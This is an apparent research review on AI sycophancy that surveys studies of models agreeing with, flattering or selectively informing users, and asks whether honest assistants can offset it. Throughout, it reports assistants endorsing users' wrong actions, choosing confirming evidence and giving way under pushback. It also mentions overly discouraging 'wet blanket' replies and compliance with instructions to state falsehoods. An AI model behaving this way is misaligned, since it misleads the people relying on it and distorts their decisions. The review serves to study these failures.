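# Can a small share of honest AI systems keep a mostly sycophantic ecosystem truthful?

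## What the question asks and how sycophantic today's systems are

AI sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users more than the evidence or the merits support. Most work on it treats it as a fault in a single system. But people increasingly consult several systems and hear secondhand what other people's assistants told them. This report examines whether a small minority of assistants that don't lean towards agreement can keep people's beliefs close to the truth.

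Suppose a man with a heavy cold plans to take antibiotics left over from last year because he believes they will shorten his illness. They will not, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. He could ask five AI assistants, mentioning the answer he expects. Four would support his plan. The fifth would explain why the antibiotics won't help and advise him not to take them. Whether he believes the fifth assistant depends only partly on how good its answer is. He may side with the majority. He may discount the other four because he has noticed that they support whatever he proposes. Or he may never see the fifth answer, because he found that assistant disagreeable last time and stopped using it.

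### Sycophancy, honesty and calibration

Sycophancy covers several different behaviours. A reply can agree with a user's false claim, such as that antibiotics cure colds. It can validate the user by praising him for taking charge of his health or endorsing his irritation with his doctor, whatever it advises about the antibiotics. It can also take a flattering tone, through deference, warmth or criticism so soft that it is easy to miss, without any false statement or outright praise. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that models represent agreement and praise separately and that researchers can turn either up or down on its own. A developer can therefore stop a model from praising users without changing its tendency to agree with them on facts.

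The definition needs the words "beyond what the evidence supports" because new evidence can justify a shift towards the user's view. If the man adds that a doctor has diagnosed a bacterial sinus infection, a good assistant should change its answer. Atwell and colleagues, in another paper that Ye and colleagues cover, therefore compare the assistant with a Bayesian agent, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. They count as sycophancy only the part of a shift towards the user that exceeds what the Bayesian agent would make on the same evidence.

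An honest system is one whose answers do not shift towards what the user believes and whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The second property is calibration, which means that 80% of the claims a system makes with 80% confidence are true. One can test for a shift by asking the same question in three fresh conversations, one in which the user states the false belief, one in which the user states the opposite belief, and one in which the user states neither. An honest system gives the same answer each time. It can still be wrong, since one in five of the claims it makes with 80% confidence is false. The dissenting reply about antibiotics would therefore have deserved some doubt even from a perfectly calibrated source. A system that contradicts every user fails the same test as a sycophantic one, because its answers also depend on what the user believes.

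### Four meanings of "a small share"

Suppose four of the ten assistants on the market are honest, and a thousand people each ask ten questions a week. Only a hundred of them use an honest assistant, and they send it two of their ten questions and the other eight to a sycophantic one. The honest share is then 40% if we count assistants, 10% if we count people who use an honest one, and 2% if we count questions.

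| What one counts | Calculation | Honest share |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the market | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| People who use an honest model at all | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Answers received by everyone together | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| Weight in the beliefs of one of the hundred, if an honest answer counts half as much | 1 of 9 | 11% |

What a person comes to believe depends on the honest share of the answers that person receives, *h*, which can differ greatly from the average across users. If 100 of 1,000 users each get 20% of their answers from honest systems and the other 900 get none, the average is 2%. Belief also depends on the trust ratio, *r*, which is how far one honest answer moves the user's belief divided by how far one sycophantic answer moves it. The honest answers' share of the total weight is then *rh* / (*rh* + 1 − *h*). With *h* fixed at 20%, this share is 11% if *r* is one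 half, and 43% if the user has learned to trust the honest source and *r* is 3.

Counting models is the least informative of these measures in the real market, because use is so concentrated. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added or closely compared, since one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both. A new honest assistant with ten million weekly users would add one to the count of models but have less than 1% as many users as OpenAI. A change in how OpenAI or Google trains its main model affects the answers that around a billion people get.

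### How often assistants are sycophantic

The same model gives both honest and sycophantic answers, at rates that depend on the subject and on how the user behaves. The best public figures come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and picked out roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. They then used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude had pushed back where it should, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoken frankly.

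By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

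A rate of 9% suggests that most of Claude's guidance is already free of sycophancy, so the honest share of the answers a Claude user receives could be high. But the figure is limited evidence because it covers one company's users, the grader was itself a Claude model, and a frank answer that passes the classifier may still be false or overconfident. The rate when users objected matters more for the man with the antibiotics. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations in which people pushed back, against 9% of the others, and people pushed back most often on relationships (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains). People who hold a false belief and hear it contradicted are especially likely to push back, so an average over all conversations probably understates the rate where false beliefs are at stake. Comparisons with human advice look worse still. Cheng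 and colleagues found that models affirm users 49% more often than people do.

Sycophancy rates also change between model versions. Anthropic's researchers collected ways users push back, used them to build synthetic conversations about relationships, and trained newer models on those conversations. They then had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. They presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, which makes it harder for the model to change course. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationships and improved in other domains too. The researchers had no version of the model trained without the new data to compare with, so they do not attribute the whole improvement to that data.

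Later reports have similar findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. The two are versions of one model from September 2026, and Anthropic upgraded both in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In each session, one AI model sets up the situation and plays the user, and another scores the transcript on several dozen points. Sycophancy, which the audit defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, was lower than in earlier Claude models. Because the scores depend on the choice of scenarios, they can be used to compare two models' sycophancy but give very little indication of how often users will encounter it.

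The same card shows why a lower sycophancy score does not necessarily mean greater honesty. Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on what the auditors call "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. It also complied more often than recent Claude models with developers' instructions to assert falsehoods that seemed to do little harm. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more wet-blanket replies. Two cards do not establish a trade-off, but training a model against agreement could plausibly make it discourage users by reflex, which is no better calibrated.

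OpenAI's public measurements are harder to use for this purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no sycophancy heading in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. The card reports that in simulated long conversations, Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant. Astra also made substantially fewer errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. An honest system needs to be accurate, but this test does not vary the user's opinion to see whether the answer changes with it.

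### Why the benchmarks disagree

Ye and colleagues show why a ranking can't settle which systems belong to the honest minority. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model gives way when the user disputes a factual answer. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses open-ended requests for advice and measures whether the model validates the user, avoids directness and accepts the user's framing of a conflict. Both results may be correct, since the two benchmarks measure different behaviours under one name. Similarly, OpenAI reported changes that reduced GPT-5's sycophancy, but GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's requests for personal advice.

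Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and classified sycophantic behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or implicitly. Forty-four of the papers cover open capitulation on checkable facts, 16 cover slanted framing or selective evidence on matters of opinion, and only one covers implied deference to the user's abilities. The thin coverage of selective evidence is the most troubling gap for anyone trying to find an honest minority of systems, because a factual sycophant, which says only true things but selects the ones that support the user's view, would pass every test that looks for false statements.

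Experts do regard such selection as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Implied and open deference to a user's position scored about the same on average, at 1.20 and 1.13. Ratings varied more for behaviour towards the person: unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while behaviour that the user would notice only through its tone or omissions scored close to neutral. Although 94.3% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, any two of them were likely to disagree about particular cases. The statistical reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect consistency. The survey also included a calibration failure, in which a model's confidence matches the user's certainty regardless of the evidence. This was one of two behaviours that did not fit clearly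 under either deference to the user's position or behaviour towards the person.

So whether a system counts as "honest" depends on the kind of question and the kind of pressure. A test of factual rebuttals is relevant to the man with the antibiotics but nearly useless for someone deciding whether to leave a partner. The same assistant could belong to the honest minority in one conversation and the sycophantic majority in another. Most benchmarks also stop after one or a few exchanges, so they can miss a model that holds firm at first and gives way in the tenth message.

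### How training on human ratings produces sycophancy

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the reward is based on human judgements of which answer is better. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 times in 100, agreeable answers will score slightly higher, and training will push the model to agree wherever that raises its score, even if no one intends this.

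Sharma and colleagues provided the classic evidence for this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five leading assistants and then examined the human preference data behind such training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of specialists agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause. This explanation also implies that sycophancy is correlated across assistants, because developers who optimise for similar ratings push their models in the same direction. Four matching replies about antibiotics may therefore carry little more information than one.

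The clearest case from a deployed product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything, including a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces much of the company's later explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal evaluations looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new version.

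## How far sycophantic advice distorts decisions

If most assistants lean towards their users' views, people who rely on them could end up with either worse or better beliefs than they would have formed alone. Their beliefs could improve because an assistant that mostly agrees with a user may also mention things the user didn't know. If their beliefs got worse, an honest minority of assistants would have to undo that damage before it could make them better. Measuring the net effect requires comparing people who got sycophantic advice with people who got none.

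### An experiment with a no-chat control

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made this comparison with 1,510 American adults. The study used 30 decision tasks that other economists had already assembled, to avoid picking a situation in which sycophancy was bound to look harmful. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill or revising a probability after a signal. Others depended on the person's preferences, such as how much of $1,000 to invest in a stock fund or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the tasks involved real money.

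Each participant did ten tasks. After reading the instructions, they said which of two directions they were leaning in, such as sending the stranger little or a lot. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided immediately. In another third, they first spent about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 with a brief prompt asking for friendly, concise replies. In the rest, they used the chatbot with one more sentence in its prompt, instructing it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

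The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 considerations relevant to the tasks, and an AI model marked which ones came up in each conversation. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, so it made 63% more arguments for the leaning than against it.

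Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choice of people who first leaned up and that of people who first leaned down. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned up chose 0.11 lower and people who had leaned down chose 0.10 higher, which shrank the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically significant in only ten. It grew by a marginally significant amount in only one task, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

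The size of this effect depends somewhat on the analysis. Three of the tasks offer only two options, so any added randomness in people's choices on those tasks automatically narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell to about 0.13, which was still significant. A narrower gap also doesn't guarantee better decisions, because both groups could converge on a wrong answer. But in the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Most people who worry about sycophancy would have expected it to increase the error.

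Sycophancy did push people apart, however. With the extra sentence in the prompt, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap in choices shrank by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from no change. At this higher level, sycophancy cancelled out the useful part of the advice. It also made people more convinced of their leaning without making them act on it more strongly. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot increased the gap in people's confidence that the right answer lay on one side or the other by 0.12 standard deviations.

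Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that it would polarize choices. Only six predicted the observed pattern, in which the chatbot brought choices together but sycophancy in itself pushed them apart.

### Why a sycophantic assistant can still inform

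Conlon and Schwardmann suggest three reasons. The main one is that people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side, so an argument against it is more likely to be new to them.

Suppose the man with the cold gives an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that the leftover antibiotics will help. An assistant raises five considerations, three for his plan and two against, and each would double or halve the odds for someone who had not thought of it. He had already thought of two of the supporting ones, so they don't change his odds. The third raises the odds to 8 to 1, and the two objections, both new to him, cut them to 2 to 1. His belief falls from 80% to 67%, although most of the considerations supported his plan. A more sycophantic assistant might give four considerations for the plan and one against. If he had already thought of three of the four, the new supporting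 point and the objection cancel out, and he stays at 80%. I chose these numbers for simplicity, but they reproduce the pattern in the experiment.

The second reason is that a little validation can make people more willing to listen to an objection. The third is that users may discount an assistant's agreement, much as an employer discounts good grades from a school where everyone gets an A. The experiment does not separate the three reasons, but other evidence counts against the third. Participants who named sycophancy as a worry about AI responded no differently from the rest, although they should have been the most likely to discount agreement.

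Several results fit the view that people learned something. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did, so the content mattered more than the tone. The effect was also nearly twice as large where participants had at first misunderstood the task (0.36 against 0.19), though that difference could be due to chance. Other explanations fit the results less well. If people had been reacting against obvious flattery, more of it should have brought choices closer together, but it moved them further apart. If the chat had only given people time to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks with longer deliberation, but it was not. Answers also became more accurate, which random noise would not have caused.

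Conlon and Schwardmann also report that the ordinary chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. This is weaker evidence of learning, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more (0.17 and 0.19), while its effect on errors was smaller and, in the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, indistinguishable from zero. Users therefore can't tell from their growing certainty whether an assistant has taught them anything.

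### Supply and demand

These results matter more because the experiment's chatbots were not unusually mild and the market is not clearly moving towards stronger sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of them were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024, and even if the slight upward drift were real, models would need about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot.

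Each model received every question from both sides, and none of the 54 was neutral on average, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find an honest minority. However, the test covers only first replies under one prompt, and it predates models released later in 2026.

Participants could ask to have the same chatbot or a different one in a later task, and for a random 1% of them the choice took effect. About 65% wanted the same one. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot, a marginally significant difference, and people rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points. Participants asked for advice more often in complex tasks and in tasks with a correct answer, which were not the tasks where it polarized them most. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings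 than people who used it less.

This suggests that companies have little to gain from making assistants more sycophantic than they are now. The experiment had no chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so it didn't test whether users would accept one.

### When the assistant chooses the evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for an assistant that supplies examples. Their user is an ideal Bayesian who has seen some data, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She samples a guess, *h*\*, from those probabilities and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores the guess and returns an example from the real process. Over many examples, her beliefs converge on the truth, or on whichever of her hypotheses is closest to it. A sycophantic assistant instead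 returns an example generated as if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as new evidence about the world.

Averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might get, her belief after the new example *d*₁ is the same as before:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The examples come from the user's own guesses, so overall they follow the pattern she already expected and give her no new information about the world. Yet a user who keeps getting examples that fit one guess grows steadily surer of it. Suppose a hundred users each give the true hypothesis 20% and a false one 80%. About 20 will guess the true one and 80 the false one. After many examples made to fit their guesses, nearly all of them are certain they guessed right. The average belief in the truth is still 20%, but about 80 people are now confident and wrong. Their only mistake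 was to assume that the examples came from the world.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

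An example chosen to fit a wrong guess can look like strong evidence for it. Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers", the numbers run from 1 to 20, and someone guesses "even numbers rising by two". The true rule allows 1,000 ordered sequences, counting repeats, while the guess allows only eight. If 8-10-12 was drawn at random, it is therefore 125 times as likely under the guess as under the true rule. If the chatbot picked it to fit the guess, it is no evidence at all. A sequence such as 14-2-8, which fits the true rule but not the guess, would have refuted the guess.

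The five groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences, all of which were meant to follow the true rule in the three conditions that specified them:

| Condition | How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Freely, with instructions to validate the participant | 11.8% |
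| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw random sequences, but rose by 5 points among users of the default chatbot and by 10 among users of the confirming one. The default and confirming groups did not differ significantly on either measure, which suggests that an ordinary model picks examples much as a deliberately sycophantic one would. People who used the agreeable chatbot did no worse than those who used the default one, so the choice of examples seems to have done more harm than the praise.

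Contrary to one prediction, the confirming group did not find the rule significantly less often than the disconfirming group. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, against 2% in the confirming group, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. Most importantly, nobody did the task without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than they would have been with no help.

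### Political attitudes

Political opinions are a harder test than tax bills or number sequences, because people hold them more strongly and have heard many of the arguments. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the unmodified model, some with a version that validated their views and some with one that challenged them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

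*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while a challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. An unmodified model had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. The validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one only when both supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A sycophantic chatbot that supplies facts is therefore more worrying than one that only flatters. Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which is more evidence that users don't discount agreement.

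### Why the results differ

The results conflict largely because the experiments use different comparison groups. In a fourth experiment, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices tried to repair faulty machine-learning programs, once with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Of the participants, 71% did not notice the sycophancy. But the corrective chatbot had unusual help from another model, which knew the solutions and had identified each user's misconceptions for it. No group worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

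| Study | Comparison | Ordinary assistant | Assistant made more sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together | No significant effect on choices; confidence 0.12 further apart |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | No significant effect on extremity | Attitudes 2.7 points more extreme |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random true examples | 5.9% found the rule, against 29.5% | 8.4% (confirming) and 11.8% (agreeable), against 29.5% |
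| Bo and colleagues | Corrective chatbot | Not tested | 5% of possible improvement, against 49% |

Ordinary assistants helped or made no clear difference compared with no relevant advice, while sycophantic ones did badly compared with unbiased examples or expert correction. Both results can hold because sycophantic advice can be better than none and still much worse than honest advice.

The distortion also depends on the task. In the 2-4-6 task, the chatbot's sequences were the only evidence, so a sequence that fit the user's guess gave the user nothing else to go on. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, a reply could endorse the user's leaning and still explain how the payoffs worked, and 38% of the considerations pointed against that leaning. An ordinary assistant's sycophancy is therefore most damaging when it determines what the user sees. The man with the antibiotics would be in that position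 if he asked only for stories of people whose colds had cleared up after taking antibiotics.

Finally, the studies measured different outcomes, and confidence appears easier to change than choices or opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their stated opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they had. But their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 4% for the ordinary version. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence that the four versions differed overall in how often confidence fell was borderline. The questions have no correct answer, so lower confidence is not necessarily better calibrated.

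### How much an honest minority has to correct

In everyday decisions like those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who get only sycophantic answers already do slightly better than people who get none, so an honest minority doesn't have to make up for harm done by the sycophantic majority. The experiment did not measure how much more an honest assistant would help than an ordinary one, but its results allow a rough estimate. Across tasks and chatbots, each additional percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing of the gap. If that relationship is causal and holds steady, going from 62% supporting considerations to 50% would narrow the gap by another 0.13 standard deviations, for a total of about 0.35. The ordinary chatbot would then already provide more than half the effect of a balanced one. A balanced assistant isn't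 necessarily an honest one, however, since the evidence often favours one side.

When the assistant selects the evidence, additional sycophantic answers raise people's confidence without informing them, so nearly all the information has to come from the honest minority. Honest answers may remove false certainty sooner than they lead people to the truth, because one counterexample can refute a false rule but finding the true one takes more. In the 2-4-6 task, where people try to work out a hidden rule for number sequences, those whose guesses the chatbot tried to disprove lost 21 points of confidence, but only 14% found the rule.

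Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more harm in politics and personal conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues have found that it makes people less willing to repair a quarrel. In these areas, an honest answer has to compete with a selection of true facts that the user regards as impartial. If users see dissent as bias, the trust ratio *r* is below 1, and honest answers carry less weight than their share. But the challenging chatbot that people judged so biased opposed whatever view the user held, so it was not an honest system. An honest system would sometimes agree, and users who had seen it do so might give its objections more weight.

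## Whether users choose assistants that agree with them

An honest assistant can correct only the people who consult it. If the man with the antibiotics stops using the one assistant that contradicted him, the honest share of the answers he receives, *h*, falls to zero, however many honest assistants are on the market. People tend to rate an assistant more highly when it agrees with them, but ratings predict only imperfectly which assistant they pick, and many people never pick one.

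### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

The most detailed evidence on ratings comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, endorsed something the user had done or was thinking of doing. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did, who endorsed it 39% of the time. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

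The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, matches the average of those three numbers. A relative increase can't be calculated for a rate of 51% against a human rate of zero, so the 49% probably means percentage points. The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit side. On general advice, the typical model took a side in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies.

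Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval. The first two rows use a scale from 1 to 7.

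| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
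| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, models that endorsed people's behaviour raised their sense of being in the right by 25% and lowered their willingness to apologise or change their behaviour by 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those whose behaviour the model had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose behaviour it had endorsed. One likely reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view much less often. Yet people rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called the endorsing models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

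In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but endorsement shifted their view of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Stated trust is therefore a weak guide to the trust ratio, *r*, which depends on how far an answer moves someone's belief.

A warm, humanlike style also did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsement increased their trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. This is mildly encouraging for honest assistants, because it suggests that developers could offer warmth without agreement.

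The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared endorsement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. In the live chat, the critical model disapproved of the user's actions whatever the conflict, so it wasn't an honest system either. The results show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not that they prefer constant approval to an assistant that approves only when they are right. Participants also didn't have to choose between two assistants.

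### A choice between three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, gave people that choice. In the last of their five studies, 500 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They then had a three-turn conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants, in random order, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

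All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to support the user's views. The neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o tends to agree by default, so a second pass by the model removed any remaining validation from the neutral assistant's replies. The challenging one questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments.

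People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. The order of the conversations and the topic made no significant difference. The published test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the other two assistants. Still, more than four people in ten preferred an assistant that did not take their side, which would be a large minority if it carried over to the market.

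People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. At least by their own account, most people liked how the conversation felt and were not mistaking agreement for good information.

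Two of the earlier studies help explain this. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, people said emotional support mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI (a gap of 0.77 standard deviations). They valued practical information about equally from both. But among 391 people who then discussed a problem with an assistant, those with the sycophantic version felt more emotionally supported than those with the neutral version (by 0.54 standard deviations), but no better informed. People seem to enjoy emotional support from an AI even though they hadn't said they wanted it.

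Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks to test whether they would tire of constant agreement, which a three-turn conversation is too short to show. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with an AI assistant about something questionable they were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. A fourth group used no AI. People with the sycophantic assistant did not tire of it. They felt more understood than people with the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice, but they were no more certain of their views.

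However, few people left the less agreeable assistants. About 16% of those in the AI groups missed at least one of the 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups. Participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so this shows only that people will tolerate weeks of neutral or challenging answers when they have some reason to stay. A person whose employer or doctor provided an honest assistant might also have such a reason.

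The other long-term effects concern friends and family, who can also give honest answers. At the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to someone close to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate study of 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant made people feel more strongly (by 0.26 standard deviations) that they had talked the matter through enough. This effect is small, but it matters for second opinions, because someone who feels that he has discussed his antibiotics enough is less likely to ask anyone else.

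### More accuracy lowers approval, but more flattery doesn't raise it

Neither Cheng's team nor Ibrahim's gave people an unmodified assistant to rate or choose, so their results can't show whether people want more agreement than they already get. Naveed and Fain did include one in their experiment on policy questions, described above. They compared it with the version told to put accuracy before agreement and remain respectful, and with two versions told to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other.

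The accurate version was much better at keeping a correct answer under pressure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. By the end, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. On general-knowledge questions without that pressure, all four versions were right 53% to 54% of the time, so the instructions had changed how the model dealt with disagreement but not what it knew.

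On five-point scales, users rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures. The ordinary version already agreed with users far more often than not, and the added flattery does not seem to have raised their approval further.

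The first of these results, which Naveed and Fain call an accuracy-approval gap, does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no correct answer, so participants never saw the accurate version being right. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. Respect fell more than trust, which fits the idea that participants disliked the manner of the disagreement at least as much as the disagreement itself. The number of exchanges was similar for all four versions, so participants did not cut the conversations short.

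In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop about being sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other versions. The final emails were no better or worse, so users comparing the results of their own work would have had no reason to switch to the accurate assistant.

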